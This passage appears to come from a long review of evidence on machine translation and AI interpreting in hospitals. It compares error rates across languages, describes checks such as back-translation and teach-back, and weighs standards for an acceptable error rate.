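The pattern was reversed for Haitian Creole. In a study of children's discharge instructions reported by Medical Xpress (2024), 33.3% of ChatGPT's translations had potentially clinically significant errors, compared with 23.3% of Google Translate's and 8.3% of professional translators'. Neither tool is more accurate in every language, so a hospital cannot infer a tool's quality in one language from its quality in another.

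Nearly all these results come from ChatGPT-4, GPT-4o or older systems, which are several generations behind current models. Error rates are probably lower today, but these studies cannot show by how much. Some studies of newer models tested a different task. Das, Shetti and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.0 and ChatGPT 5.0 write eye surgery consent forms in Hindi and Kannada from scratch instead of translating them from English.

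### Conflicting results in Chinese

Results for Spanish agree fairly well across studies. In a 2025 comparison by Ray and colleagues, which Elliott and colleagues summarize, GPT-4o scored 98.3 out of 100 on personalized instructions for children, compared with 96.7 for professional translators. The raters, who were also professional translators, preferred GPT-4o's translations 52% of the time and the human translations 20% of the time.

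Results for Chinese differ widely. Martos and colleagues, in Seattle, found a clinically impactful error in 88% of machine-translated sets, while Kong and colleagues found a potentially harmful one in 4% to 6%. Better software cannot explain most of that gap, because professional translators in the Seattle study also made clinically impactful errors in 59% of sets, about ten times Google Translate's rate in Kong's study. The studies must have measured errors differently. The Seattle raters read the Chinese and counted any error that could delay care. Kong's physicians read English back-translations and counted only harm they considered clinically significant or life-threatening. The back-translators may also have unknowingly corrected some errors.

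Back-translation can also miss text that the model left in English. An untranslated drug instruction would match the original perfectly, but the patient would not be able to read it. One research question in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026) is whether high scores in low-resource languages reflect real translation or leftover English words.

*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Accuracy of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), presented at an emergency medicine conference in May, compared Google Translate and ChatGPT-4o with professional medical interpreters. The tools and the interpreters each translated 53 randomly chosen instructions into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Simplified Chinese. Clinicians had written the instructions themselves, and the researchers kept the spelling and grammar mistakes. Other interpreters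 scored all 477 translations on the same four qualities as in Seattle, without knowing who or what had produced them. Both tools were noninferior to the professional translations on all four qualities in Chinese, and on all but fluency in Spanish and Portuguese.

The noninferiority margin was 0.5 points, two and a half times as wide as in Seattle. That difference probably explains little of the disagreement, because applying the wider margin to the Seattle scores would change only one of the 16 verdicts, the near miss on Spanish meaning. The machine would still have failed on every score in Chinese. The software, the raters and the human comparator are more likely causes. Written translation is a different skill from interpreting, so the medical interpreters may have produced weaker translations for the machine to match than the professional translators in Seattle did.

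The conference team also found no significant difference in the frequency of clinically significant errors. Like the Spanish comparison in Seattle, this result is limited because a sample of 53 instructions can miss a sizable gap. The raters often mistook machine translations for professional ones, so recognizing the machine's style probably did not bias their scores much.

Programs such as BLEU score a translation automatically by counting the words and phrases it shares with a reference version. *Researchers Examine Safety Risks in AI-Generated Translation of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Lammert, 2026) describes a University of Colorado study, led by William Mundo, that compared such scores with clinicians' reviews of Spanish translations by large language models. The scores often missed wrong medication instructions, omitted return precautions, and errors of negation and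 urgency. A translation that turns "take with food" into "do not take with food" can still score acceptably because it shares most of its words with the correct version.

### Editing the machine's draft

In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps to have a translator correct a written translation before a patient sees it. They chose 20 passages, averaging 75 words, from discharge instructions at a children's hospital in Boston. In December 2024 they had GPT-4o translate them from English into Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, Simplified Chinese, Somali and Spanish. One professional linguist then edited the machine translation, and another translated the English independently. Twelve linguists, 16 clinicians and 14 family caregivers, all fluent in the language they judged, rated the translations.

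Unedited GPT-4o translations were about as good as professional ones in Spanish and Bengali, somewhat worse in Chinese and Arabic, and worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian, they scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for professional translations, and editing raised their score to 3.9. Edited translations scored higher than professional ones on overall quality in Armenian, Bengali and Spanish and matched them in the other three languages. Raters preferred the edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%.

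Editing a machine-translated draft took an average of 7.1 minutes per passage, compared with 16.8 minutes for translating from scratch. The time saved depended on the draft. In Armenian, where the draft was poor, editing took 11.2 minutes and translation 13.0. The Somali draft was also poor, but editing took only 3.9 minutes, compared with 21.0 for translation, and the edited version scored below the professional one on adequacy and fluency. The Somali editors may have trusted the draft too readily, although the times alone are not proof.

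The raters agreed with one another only moderately in five of the six languages, and 20 passages is a small sample, but the finding fits the other evidence. Even in languages where GPT-4o's scores matched the professionals', such as Bengali, raters chose its unedited version less often than either alternative.

### A cancer booklet and a consent form in Bengali

Almost all of this research measures experts' opinions of a translation. None of the 19 studies in Elliott's review involved patients. Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues (2026), in *Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent*, tested whether readers understood the translation. In spring 2025 they recruited 123 healthy adults in London who preferred to receive medical information in Bengali or Sylheti, a related, mainly spoken language. Each person read a Bengali version of a booklet on treating myeloma, a blood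 cancer, and was randomly assigned a translation by either a professional translator or Google Translate. The English original was an "easy read" edition designed for accessibility.

An independent assessor who did not know the source of either version gave the professional translation 73 out of 100, a pass by the standards of Britain's Chartered Institute of Linguists, and Google Translate's version 51, a fail. Google Translate's version contained 11 critical errors, defined as those that completely change the meaning or make the text unusable, compared with 1 in the professional version. Its Bengali text told the patient to kill as many myeloma cells as possible, although the English said that the medicine helps to do this.

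Readers understood the machine translation and the professional translation about equally badly. The main test was whether they understood that treatment could prolong and improve life but not cure the disease. Ten of the 61 people (16.4%) who read the machine translation understood this, as did 9 of the 60 (15%) who read the professional translation.

The study does not show that the 11 critical errors were harmless. Almost everyone failed the test, so it could not show much difference between the two groups, and the adjusted odds ratio of 0.99 had a confidence interval from 0.33 to 2.99. One of the two questions was a true-or-false question about whether the medicines can cure the disease completely. Only 39% of the machine translation group and 48% of the professional translation group answered it correctly, although guessing would give 50% on average. Blank answers counted as wrong, but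 the result still suggests that many people finished the booklet without learning its main point. The study does show that an accurate translation is not enough if the booklet itself fails to inform its readers.

One or two weeks later, 91 of the participants completed a simulated consent consultation with a doctor and a professional interpreter. Half received the usual English consent form, and half a professionally translated one with Bengali and English on adjacent lines. Understanding of the aim of treatment was 60% with the bilingual form and 35% with the English one. Hibbs and colleagues suggest that people could follow the Bengali as they listened, and that interpreters could read out the translated medical terms instead of improvising them. Because a person translated the form, these results don't show whether a machine could have produced it.

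In Bengali, GPT-4o matched professional translators in Brewster and colleagues' test, while Google Translate failed in Hibbs and colleagues' London study. Hibbs and colleagues had chosen Google Translate because earlier research favored dedicated translation programs over language models in Bengali, and because many British health organizations use a website tool that relies on it. The two studies differed in text and scoring as well as software, but their results are a reason not to assume that the tool already on a hospital's website is the best one available.

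### From paper to conversation

Languages probably rank similarly in written and spoken translation. Software translated written text well in Spanish and poorly in Somali and Armenian, and in Feinberg's test, Google Translate's voice mode did far better in Spanish than in Burmese or Swahili. Apps that chain speech recognition, translation and a synthetic voice rely on a translation model, so they are poorly suited to conversation in languages where written translation fails. A good written result does not show that the speech recognition or synthetic voice works.

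Good results on written text also don't show how well machine translation handles the patient's half of the conversation, since all these teams translated out of English. The apps that Lee and colleagues tested on speech did better in that direction than into English.

Discharge instructions often contain typing errors, abbreviations and missing words, but speech adds interruptions and self-corrections. Speakers can, however, choose simpler sentences. In a 2011 study of a warfarin leaflet that Elliott and colleagues summarize, raters preferred a professional Spanish translation to Google Translate's for complex sentences but had no preference for sentences with a single clause. Other evidence on whether easier text reduces errors is mixed. Brewster's 2024 study of pediatric instructions found almost no link between readability and translation quality.

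Human review of written translations takes too long to use in conversation. Brewster's editors needed about seven minutes for a passage that a doctor could say aloud in half a minute. US rules already require a qualified person to check machine translations of critical text, and a hospital can comply by holding back an instruction sheet for a few minutes. Doctors and patients cannot wait that long after each sentence. At most, they can glance at the transcript, which cannot reveal a mistranslation.

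Patients can reread written instructions at home and show them to a pharmacist or a bilingual neighbor, who may catch a mistake. But if no one catches it, a patient may keep rereading a wrong dose that they might have forgotten had they heard it once from an app. Written instructions also don't help patients who cannot read their own language.

Unlike a leaflet, a conversation lets patients ask questions. In the London study, 35% of people understood the aim of treatment after an interpreted consultation with an English form, compared with 16% after reading the booklet. The comparison is loose because the people in the consultation had already encountered the subject once and some of the original readers had dropped out. But the best result came from using speech and checked text together. A clinician with only an app could do something similar by providing a professionally checked sheet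 for the predictable parts of a visit, such as doses and warning signs, and using the app for the patient's questions, though none of these teams tested that combination.

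## Whether errors are noticed before they harm the patient

A mistranslated dose does no harm if someone corrects it before the patient takes the drug. The clinician or the patient may notice the error during the conversation, software may flag it, or the clinician may discover it by asking the patient to repeat the plan. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards, mostly on written text, and all of those tested miss some errors that could harm patients.

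### The clinician

Clinicians who don't speak the patient's language can judge only the English half of the conversation. They can correct the app's transcript of their own words and ask again when an English answer makes no sense. A doctor will question a translation that says a child has used 2,000 diapers, but has no reason to question "I have chest pain" when the patient actually denied having any.

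The clinician's feeling that a visit went well is also weak evidence that no error occurred. In the live test by Hudelson and Chappuis in Geneva, health workers said they had achieved their goals in 43 of 52 consultations (82.7%) but were satisfied with the communication in only 28 (53.8%). They blamed lack of practice with the app and difficulty understanding patients. They felt they had understood the patient well enough in 37 consultations, so in at least six they reported achieving their goals without understanding the patient well enough. Some goals, such as a simple examination, may require little information from the patient, but a doctor can also miss a symptom and still count the goal as met.

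Patients were more positive, and 36 of the 41 who answered found the communication easy. Patients were usually asked by their own health workers, who often forgot. Hudelson and Chappuis suspect that some may have skipped the question after difficult visits.

In the 15 visits that a researcher observed, people tended to watch the listener's face while the app spoke. They took a furrowed brow or a laugh as a sign that something had gone wrong, and usually rephrased or asked for clarification. Sometimes listeners let a poor translation pass because they had understood the gist. Watching for reactions works for errors that sound odd, but Hudelson and Chappuis acknowledge that important misunderstandings may have gone unnoticed.

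### The patient

Patients may be poor at spotting translation errors in their own language. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C., who played a role similar to the patient's. The visitors read Spanish messages with English translations and chose which of two pictures matched each message. Some translations contained errors that the researchers had selected or induced. For example, one message was about stepping on letters and signs in many languages, but its translation began with "Write", which pointed to a picture of handwritten notes instead of a decorated floor.

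Misleading errors led visitors with little or no Spanish to choose wrongly more often, but did not affect those with good Spanish. Visitors who knew no Spanish did not rate clumsy translations, such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed one, as worse than correct ones. The type of error did not significantly affect people's confidence in their choices.

Only 63 visitors spoke no Spanish, so the study could have missed a modest ability to spot errors. Patients might also notice more errors than the museum visitors did, because they have more at stake and know things such as which drugs they already take. But a sick patient listening to a phone has less time to think than a visitor reading a sentence.

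An error that a patient notices can still cause harm if the patient doesn't mention it. Khan and colleagues surveyed families of hospitalized children (Medical Xpress, 2022). Families with limited English were one-fourth as likely as English-proficient families to say they would freely speak up about something that might adversely affect their child's care, and one-fifth as likely to say they would question a provider's decisions.

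Even an imperfect translation app may help catch errors if the alternative is no interpreter at all. Lion, who has studied barriers to interpreter use in emergency departments, explains in *Google Translate for ED Discharge Instructions 'Not Ready for Prime Time'* that parents without an interpreter have no way to raise concerns, such as an allergy or an amount of medicine that looks different from what they give at home.

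### The human interpreter

A human interpreter can stop and ask for clarification before passing on a mistake. The professional interpreters in the California recordings often did this, but nobody counted how many errors it prevented.

When staff use an app, there is usually no interpreter listening who could catch its errors. In Geneva, interpreters booked for a visit waited outside, and staff could phone one for unplanned visits. Staff called in an interpreter for the two patients who could not read, after both became flustered and kept forgetting to tap the microphone. An interpreter on call can help only once someone realizes that the app is failing, and nobody has a reason to call one when a mistranslation is believable. No study appears to have measured how many of an app's errors an interpreter would catch by listening in.

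### Back-translation and quality estimation

Clinicians can also check a translation on screen, using back-translation or quality estimation. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in a randomized experiment with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese.

Researchers used Google Translate to put 28 sentences from six real sets of emergency discharge instructions into Chinese, deliberately including sentences likely to cause errors. Three bilingual physicians judged 13 of the translations inadequate and judged that nine posed at least a moderate clinical risk. Sixty-five physicians then saw only the English and the Chinese and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient. They decided again after 35 of them saw Google's translation of the Chinese back into English and the other 30 saw a quality estimation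 program's label, which indicated whether the translation kept all, most, or only some of the original meaning.

Mehandru and colleagues weighted each decision by the physician's confidence, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. Without help, the two groups of physicians scored only 7.9 and 11.2 on what appears to be a scale from −100 to 100, where 0 means that right and wrong decisions cancel out. Quality estimation raised one group's score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation barely changed the other's, from 7.9 to 8.6.

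Back-translation did much better on the dangerous sentences. The table shows, for seven of the 28 sentences, the share of physicians who made the right decision.

| Subject of the sentence | Risk posed by the translation | With back-translation | With quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
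| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| No alcohol or driving with an opioid painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Avoiding ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Back-translation probably failed to improve the overall score because it also made physicians distrust good translations. A correct Chinese sentence may come back as strange English. The quality estimation program, by contrast, tended to overrate translations, and it labeled two of the nine risky ones as keeping the original meaning. The cutoffs for its labels were also fragile. The researchers set them using one bilingual physician's judgments of 125 sentences. On a scale from −1 to 1, a score above 0.101 meant that the translation kept the original meaning, and a score below 0.072 meant that it missed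 significant parts.

False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where a smaller share of translations is wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 sentences contain a serious error, and a check flags 90% of the sentences with serious errors and 20% of the others. It would produce about 24 warnings, 19 of them false, and a busy clinician might soon stop reading the warnings.

Back-translation can also hide an error. When the app in Toronto turned a question about a child's drinking into one about alcohol, a back-translation might well have read "Is he drinking?", which would have looked right.

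### Later tests of on-screen checks

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested newer kinds of check with 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each person read 20 pieces of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbor, first without help and then with one of four checks. Half of the translations were safe, so guessing would score about 50%.

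- A table of questions about the English text, with answers drawn from the original and from a back-translation, led to 76.5% correct decisions.
- Back-translation alone led to 71.6%.
- A written assessment by a language model led to 69.3%.
- Colored highlights on suspected errors led to 64.7%.

All the checks significantly improved participants' decisions except the highlights, which appeared on the Spanish text that participants couldn't read. The question table was significantly better than the written assessments and the highlights, but not significantly better than back-translation. Participants found the written assessments as helpful as the question table, but the assessments led them to change a right decision to a wrong one 13.3% of the time, compared with 7.8% for the table.

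Even with the best check, people got about one decision in four wrong, and with most checks they were better at confirming good translations than at spotting bad ones. The researchers created the errors by altering correct translations, so these may be easier or harder to spot than real errors. Llama 3, a model from 2024, wrote the assessments and questions, and a current model would probably write better ones.

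Neither Mehandru and colleagues nor Ki and colleagues tested conversation. Reading a back-translation before the patient hears each sentence would lengthen a visit already slowed by waiting for the app. It would also check only the clinician's words. Ki and colleagues point out that back-translation is unsuitable for someone who can read only the translation, as is the case for the clinician when the patient speaks. The patient would have to check the translation of their own words, for example by reading or hearing the English version translated back into their language.

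### Teach-back

Teach-back, in which patients repeat the plan in their own words, can reveal an error without anyone having to judge the translation. If the plan was one tablet and the patient says two, something has gone wrong, whether in the app, the doctor's explanation or the patient's memory. Patients often misunderstand. The review *The safety of health care for ethnic minority patients* reports that 54% of Spanish-speaking parents made dosing errors after discharge, compared with 25% of English-speaking parents.

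Teach-back does not catch errors in the translation of what the patient told the doctor, unless the doctor also repeats the patient's history for the patient to confirm. If an app translates the patient's answer, an error in that translation may hide an earlier error or create a false alarm. The app has to translate the answer into English, and apps did worse in that direction both in Toronto and in the test by Lee and colleagues.

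No study appears to have measured how many machine interpreting errors teach-back catches. The nearest evidence comes from *Language-Related Safety Disparities Following a Health Literacy-Informed Rounds Intervention* (Yin, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which followed 1,666 hospitalized children at seven centers. Partway through the study, the centers introduced a structured way of talking with families during ward rounds. Before the change, 18.8% of children whose parents were more comfortable in another language than in English suffered preventable harm, compared with 7.6% of other children. Afterward, the figures were 6.4% and 5.3%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

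The program combined several techniques, so the result does not show what teach-back would do alone. The result also rests on only 147 children whose parents preferred another language. Based on the percentages, 13 of them were harmed before the change and 5 after it. The final comparison is consistent with anything from less than half the odds of harm to almost four times the odds.

### Errors that reach the medical record

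An error that nobody catches during the visit can end up in the notes that other clinicians rely on. Rabotin and colleagues used recordings of five scripted visits in which three medical students played a Spanish-speaking patient, an English-speaking clinician and an interpreter. The script included 20 interpreter errors. In August 2025, the team played the recordings to two AI note-taking programs. One copied 11 of the errors (55%) into its notes and the other copied 12 (60%).

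| Errors in the script | Number | Copied by scribe A | Copied by scribe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Substitutions | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Additions | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| In interpreting the patient | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| In interpreting the clinician | 10 | 3 | 2 |

The scribes probably copied fewer errors from the clinician's side because they could hear the original English. But a correct note can hide an interpreter's mistake. When the interpreter told a patient to take Tylenol every four hours instead of every six, both notes recorded six. The next doctor to read the chart could not tell from it that the patient had heard four.

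The scribes also recorded answers to questions that the patient never heard. In one visit, the clinician asked about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes stated that the patient had no black stools. Rabotin and colleagues counted such cases as copied errors. Without these cases, the rates fall to 45% and 55%.

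Twenty scripted errors are too few to estimate how often this happens in practice, and the errors came from a human interpreter rather than an app. An app's mistakes could reach a scribe in the same way, as spoken English. A scribe that understands both languages might also help catch errors. One of the two scribes recorded wheezing and a yellow crust on a rash, which the patient's side had mentioned in Spanish but the interpreter had left out. A scribe that did this reliably could alert the clinician to such omissions before the patient went home.

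### From language barrier to adverse event

An adverse event is harm caused by medical care rather than by the illness. *Language proficiency and adverse events in US hospitals* (Divi, Koss and colleagues, 2007) analyzed 1,083 incident reports that six hospitals collected over seven months in 2005, including 251 about patients with limited English proficiency (LEP). Of the reports detailed enough to classify, 49.1% of those about patients with LEP involved physical harm, compared with 29.5% of those about English speakers. Communication failures contributed to 52.4% of reports about patients with LEP and 35.9% of those about English speakers.

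These figures, often cited as evidence that patients with LEP suffer more harm, are shares of reported events rather than rates per patient. Suppose that both groups have 100 events, 30 of them harmful. If staff report every event among English speakers, 30% of the reports will involve harm. If they report all 30 harmful events among patients with LEP but only 30 of the 70 harmless ones, because those patients find it harder to point out small problems, the share will be 50%, even though both groups had the same number of harmful events. One hospital also supplied 157 of the 251 LEP reports, and staff rarely recorded whether an interpreter was present.

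The study by Yin and colleagues is stronger evidence because the researchers looked for harm in every child's record and interviewed families, instead of relying on staff to file reports. Before the new way of conducting rounds began, children whose parents preferred a language other than English had about three times the odds of preventable harm, after adjustment for differences such as chronic illness and length of stay.

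Other studies have found smaller or less certain differences. In *Are Language Barriers Associated With Serious Medical Events in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients?*, 14 of 97 children who had a serious medical event needed an interpreter (14.4%), compared with 53 of 475 similar children without such an event (11.2%). Those counts give an odds ratio of about 1.3 (confidence interval 0.7 to 2.5), so the difference could be due to chance.

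*Association Between Language Use and ICU Transfer and Serious Adverse Events* covers children whose condition worsened so much that staff called an emergency team. Those whose families used a language other than English were 10% more likely to go to intensive care, but no more likely to die or suffer an adverse event. Within this group, children with one or two interpreted conversations a day were 21% less likely to go to intensive care than those with fewer than one. Interpreting may not be the reason, since staff may have had less time to arrange an interpreter for the children who were deteriorating fastest.

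### Whether machine interpreting has affected patients' health

No published study appears to have linked machine interpreting to patient outcomes. Feinberg and colleagues note that research on live voice translation has mostly measured satisfaction and whether clinicians achieved their goals. Hudelson and Chappuis found only two earlier studies of live use, both limited to Spanish. Most other tests used scripts, actors or recordings, so the researchers had no patients whose health they could follow.

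Individual cases cannot make up for the missing evidence. The Linguist, a magazine for language professionals, describes the 2020 death of two-year-old Awaab Ishak after prolonged exposure to mold in his home. Days earlier, hospital staff had used Google Translate to communicate with his mother, who spoke very little English. Their use of the app does not show that it mistranslated anything, or that an interpreter would have changed the outcome.

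Hospital records make it hard to study the link between translation errors and patient harm. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, found that none of the hospitals it consulted tracked safety events by patients' language. *Understanding how language barriers in the paediatric emergency care setting influences safety* cites an Australian study in which staff documented an interpreter in only one of 78 emergency visits by patients with limited English proficiency. If hospitals seldom record whether an interpreter was present, they are unlikely to record that a nurse used a translation app, so someone investigating a wrong dose might never learn that an app had translated the instructions.

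## How to decide what error rate is acceptable

Every way of communicating across a language barrier produces some errors, so a hospital has to decide how many it will accept from machine translation and what to compare it with. Some people think machine translation should be as accurate as a qualified interpreter. Others think it only has to be better than what the patient would otherwise get. Still others want a fixed limit on dangerous errors, whatever the alternative. These standards can conflict, because an app may be much better than gestures and still make too many mistakes for a conversation about chemotherapy.

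### As good as a qualified interpreter

Interpreters' professional bodies generally use the qualified interpreter as the benchmark. Roat (2024), in *Guidance For Healthcare Organizations Evaluating the Potential Use of AI-generated Interpreting*, lists the questions that the National Council on Interpreting in Health Care (NCIHC), an American nonprofit, wants hospitals to ask before they buy a machine interpreter. These include how accurate the software is in each language and how its confidence scores compare with those for a session with a qualified interpreter. Patients and clinicians should be able to choose a human interpreter every time.

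Many of Roat's questions concern what interpreters do about errors. They include how the software will correct itself, ask openly for clarification, notice that a listener is confused, and speak up when a patient is in immediate danger. An app that did none of this would be less safe than an interpreter with the same error rate, because more of its errors would go uncorrected.

*Interpreting with Integrity* (2024) recommends a human interpreter for any conversation that is not low-risk. It was published by the SAFE-AI Task Force, whose members come largely from interpreting companies and professional associations. Under its scheme, a machine may interpret a low-risk conversation if the content is simple, or if the content is complex but the software can handle it and a person oversees it. The scheme has no step for cases where no available interpreter speaks the patient's language.

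The best argument for this standard is that hospitals owe these patients an interpreter. If an app only had to beat a hospital's existing service, the hospitals that had most neglected interpreting could most easily justify using one. Lopez Vera argues that routinely replacing qualified interpreters with software would normalize a lower standard of care for people who don't speak English. NCIHC (2025) warns that machine interpreting can look like a "quick fix" when no interpreter is available.

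Some members of these bodies could lose work to machines, but the members' interests differ. According to Haynes (2026), in *AI and Language Access in Health Care*, the task force's founding members include a training specialist at Boostlingo, which sells live AI translation.

A harder problem is deciding which interpreter the machine should match. Google Translate did worse in Amharic than in Spanish, but it came closer to matching a human in Amharic because the Amharic interpreter whom Feinberg and colleagues tested made so many errors. Haynes reports that the start-up Opalite advertises a study with Johns Hopkins Medicine in which its translations were better than those of certified interpreters. A result like that could mean that the software was excellent or that the interpreters performed worse than usual.

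### Better than what the patient would otherwise get

Clinicians who use translation apps usually defend them by citing interpreter delays and shortages. Palmer reports in *Doctors Often Turn to Google Translate to Talk to Patients* that hospitals with interpreters for common languages may still have long waits or no one who speaks a particular dialect. Elaine Khoong, an internist at the University of California, San Francisco, told Palmer that doctors use Google Translate "under the table."

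Contra Costa Health, a public health system in California, has 11 full-time interpreters for its hospitals, clinics and detention facilities. They cover more than a dozen languages, including rare ones such as Khmu. Nights are especially hard to staff. Employees told Haynes that some emergency and maternity patients spoke languages that even the outside phone service couldn't cover. County policy requires a person to check any clinical machine translation, but gives clinicians limited discretion in emergencies, for example to share treatment instructions when no interpreter is available.

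When a Khmu speaker is in labor at night and no interpreter is available, it makes little difference that a certified interpreter would have done better than the app. Lopez Vera criticizes the use of AI as a routine substitute for interpreters, but explicitly leaves aside whether it can be preferable to no interpretation. Singh and colleagues also reject replacing interpreters, but they see a role for LingualAI in urgent visits, after hours and in clinics with few resources. The two positions are compatible, since Lopez Vera is concerned with what a hospital should buy, and Singh and colleagues with what a doctor should do with the resources available at the time.

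An exception for emergencies could become routine, because whether an interpreter counts as "available" depends partly on what a hospital will pay. Singh and colleagues estimate that LingualAI costs three or four cents for a ten-minute conversation, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for a phone or video interpreter. California organizations gave Haynes a higher price for phone interpreting, about $2 to $5 a minute. With a gap that large, a manager could easily decide that ten minutes is too long to wait for an interpreter.

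This standard also has the least evidence behind it. None of the speech tests described earlier compared an app with a relative, a bilingual receptionist or a conversation without any help. At the error rate that Feinberg's team measured, an app would make 4.7 clinically significant errors in 14 segments. That figure is hard to compare with the five serious errors per visit that ad hoc interpreters made in the California clinic recordings, because the two research teams defined serious errors differently and a whole visit contains far more speech than 14 segments.

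Having no translation help may also be less dangerous than it seems. When a doctor and patient cannot understand each other, both usually know it, and the doctor can order an extra test or keep the patient under observation. If an app gives a believable but wrong translation, they don't know they have misunderstood each other, so the doctor may not take these precautions.

### A fixed limit on dangerous errors

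A machine can match its comparator and still be dangerous if the comparator is bad. In Seattle, professional translators made at least one clinically impactful error in 59% of the Chinese instruction sheets, so a machine with the same rate would have counted as equal to a human. Supporters of a fixed limit therefore want to judge a machine's errors without reference to a comparator. Lopez Vera calls for regulators and accrediting bodies to set minimum standards for certifying and independently auditing these tools, particularly for high-stakes and consent conversations.

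Kokorelias and colleagues set limits by topic. AI may translate scheduling notices after basic checks, and routine discharge instructions if staff verify the translation and use teach-back. Discussions of consent, complex diagnoses, mental health and the end of life require a professional interpreter. Staff should stop and get an interpreter whenever they are unsure the patient has understood.

Basing the acceptable error rate on a conversation's risk protects patients only if staff can judge that risk in advance. For example, a patient may mention chest pain while a receptionist is using an app to book a routine appointment. The severity of an error depends on what the patient says, which staff don't know until the app has translated it.

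A limit can also be numerical. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) describes a scoring method that assigns 10 penalty points to a major error and 100 to a critical error, one that makes the translation unusable and may cause harm. Evaluators multiply each penalty by a weight for the type of error, add up the results and compare the total with the maximum allowed. If the weight is 1 and the maximum is below 100, a translation with a single critical error fails.

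There is no agreed acceptable error rate for medical interpreting. In *SAFE AI Task Force and CoSET Release "AI Interpreting Solutions Evaluation Toolkit"*, the task force leaves performance metrics to a later part of its toolkit. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* quotes a September 2025 paper that found no detailed federal or professional guidance on implementing AI translation. Federal rules don't define a "critical" conversation, the attorney Deeana Jang told Haynes, so each health system decides for itself which conversations are critical.

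Any fixed limit on the error rate would also be awkward to apply. If a hospital allowed clinically significant errors in no more than 5% of segments, the interpreters tested by Feinberg and colleagues would just pass as a group, at 4.8%, but the Amharic interpreter would fail, at 21%. The app would fail in all six languages. If the hospital then banned the app without finding an interpreter, its patients would have neither, and the error rate would not include the resulting harm.

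### What patients want

Patients have had little say in choosing among these standards. In the largest survey, which the SAFE-AI Task Force published in 2024, only 8% of respondents agreed that a machine interpreter was better than none, and only 9% would prefer a machine if they had to pay for the interpreter themselves. The 2,543 respondents came from 82 countries, but most of them probably request or provide interpreting rather than depend on it. One set of questions drew answers from 243 end-users and up to 1,819 requestors and providers.

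Fifty-four percent of the end-users thought machine interpreting mostly or totally suitable for low-risk conversations, and 16% thought so for high-risk ones. Clinicians treat urgency as a reason to use an app, but fewer of the end-users found machines suitable for urgent conversations (26%) than for non-urgent ones (40%). They were not asked to choose between a machine now and a human interpreter in an hour, so their answers do not show that they would rather wait.

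Patients who have used a translation app tend to be more positive about it than clinicians are. In the Geneva hospital test, 84% of patients were willing to use machine translation in the future, compared with 73% of health workers. Kokorelias and colleagues cite a review in which even imperfect machine interpreting often reassured patients, while clinicians worried about errors and lost nuance. This reassurance is a weak argument for the app, because patients can't tell which sentences it got wrong, but it does suggest that many patients highly value being able to talk to a doctor at all.

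Some patients may tell a translation app less than they would tell a person. For *Designing Beyond Language*, Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 people who help Spanish-speaking patients through the American health system. The interviewees said patients might distrust AI because of the need to disclose sensitive information, unreliable access to technology and low literacy. These views are secondhand because the researchers chose not to begin with patients, partly to avoid burdening them. If a patient says less because they are using an app, the app's error rate won't reflect the missing information.

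### Weighing errors against delay

The first two standards become easier to compare when both sides of the decision go into one sum. For any way of bridging the language gap:

expected harm = segments × error rate × chance an error is missed × severity + harm of waiting or going without

An interpreter usually has a lower error rate than a translation app but may take longer to reach, while the app is available immediately. The best option is the one with the lowest total harm from errors and delay. Where measurements exist, the inputs below come from Feinberg and colleagues.

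| Input | Value | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Segments in the conversation | 14 | Assumed, to match the number tested in each language |
| Segments with a clinically significant error | App 33.3%, interpreter 4.8% | Measured in early 2026, for the doctor's speech only |
| Chance that an error is missed | 50% | Assumed |
| Severity of a missed error | 1 unit for both | Assumed |
| Harm of waiting for the interpreter | Unknown | Solved for below |

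On average, the interpreter would leave about 0.3 uncaught errors (14 × 4.8% × 50%) and the app about 2.3 (14 × 33.3% × 50%). The app is the better choice only if waiting for the interpreter would harm the patient more than the app's two additional uncaught clinically significant errors. A half-hour wait would rarely do that much harm at a routine blood pressure visit, but it could do far more to a patient with a suspected stroke.

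For Spanish, the app made errors in 2 of 14 segments and the interpreter in none. If half of all errors are caught, one of the app's errors remains, so the app is the better choice when waiting for the interpreter would do more harm than one uncaught error. This calculation favors the interpreter, because 14 correct segments don't prove that the interpreter never makes mistakes. If the interpreter's true error rate were 3.6%, the average for Spanish and Vietnamese, the break-even point would fall to 0.75 uncaught errors.

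The assumption that people catch half the errors strongly affects the break-even point, which for all six languages would double to four uncaught errors if people caught none and drop to 0.4 if they caught 90%. Catch rates have been measured only for written sentences, and the experiment with physicians who knew no Chinese showed that the rate depends heavily on the kind of check. *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) warns that quality estimation generally helps physicians but fails to detect the most severe errors.

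That warning exposes a weakness in the formula, which multiplies averages and so assumes that people catch dangerous errors as often as mild ones. Suppose a visit contains ten errors, nine with a severity of 1 and one with a severity of 100, and people catch five of them. The remaining harm is 5 if the severe error is one of the five and 104 if it isn't, but the formula gives 54.5 in both cases.

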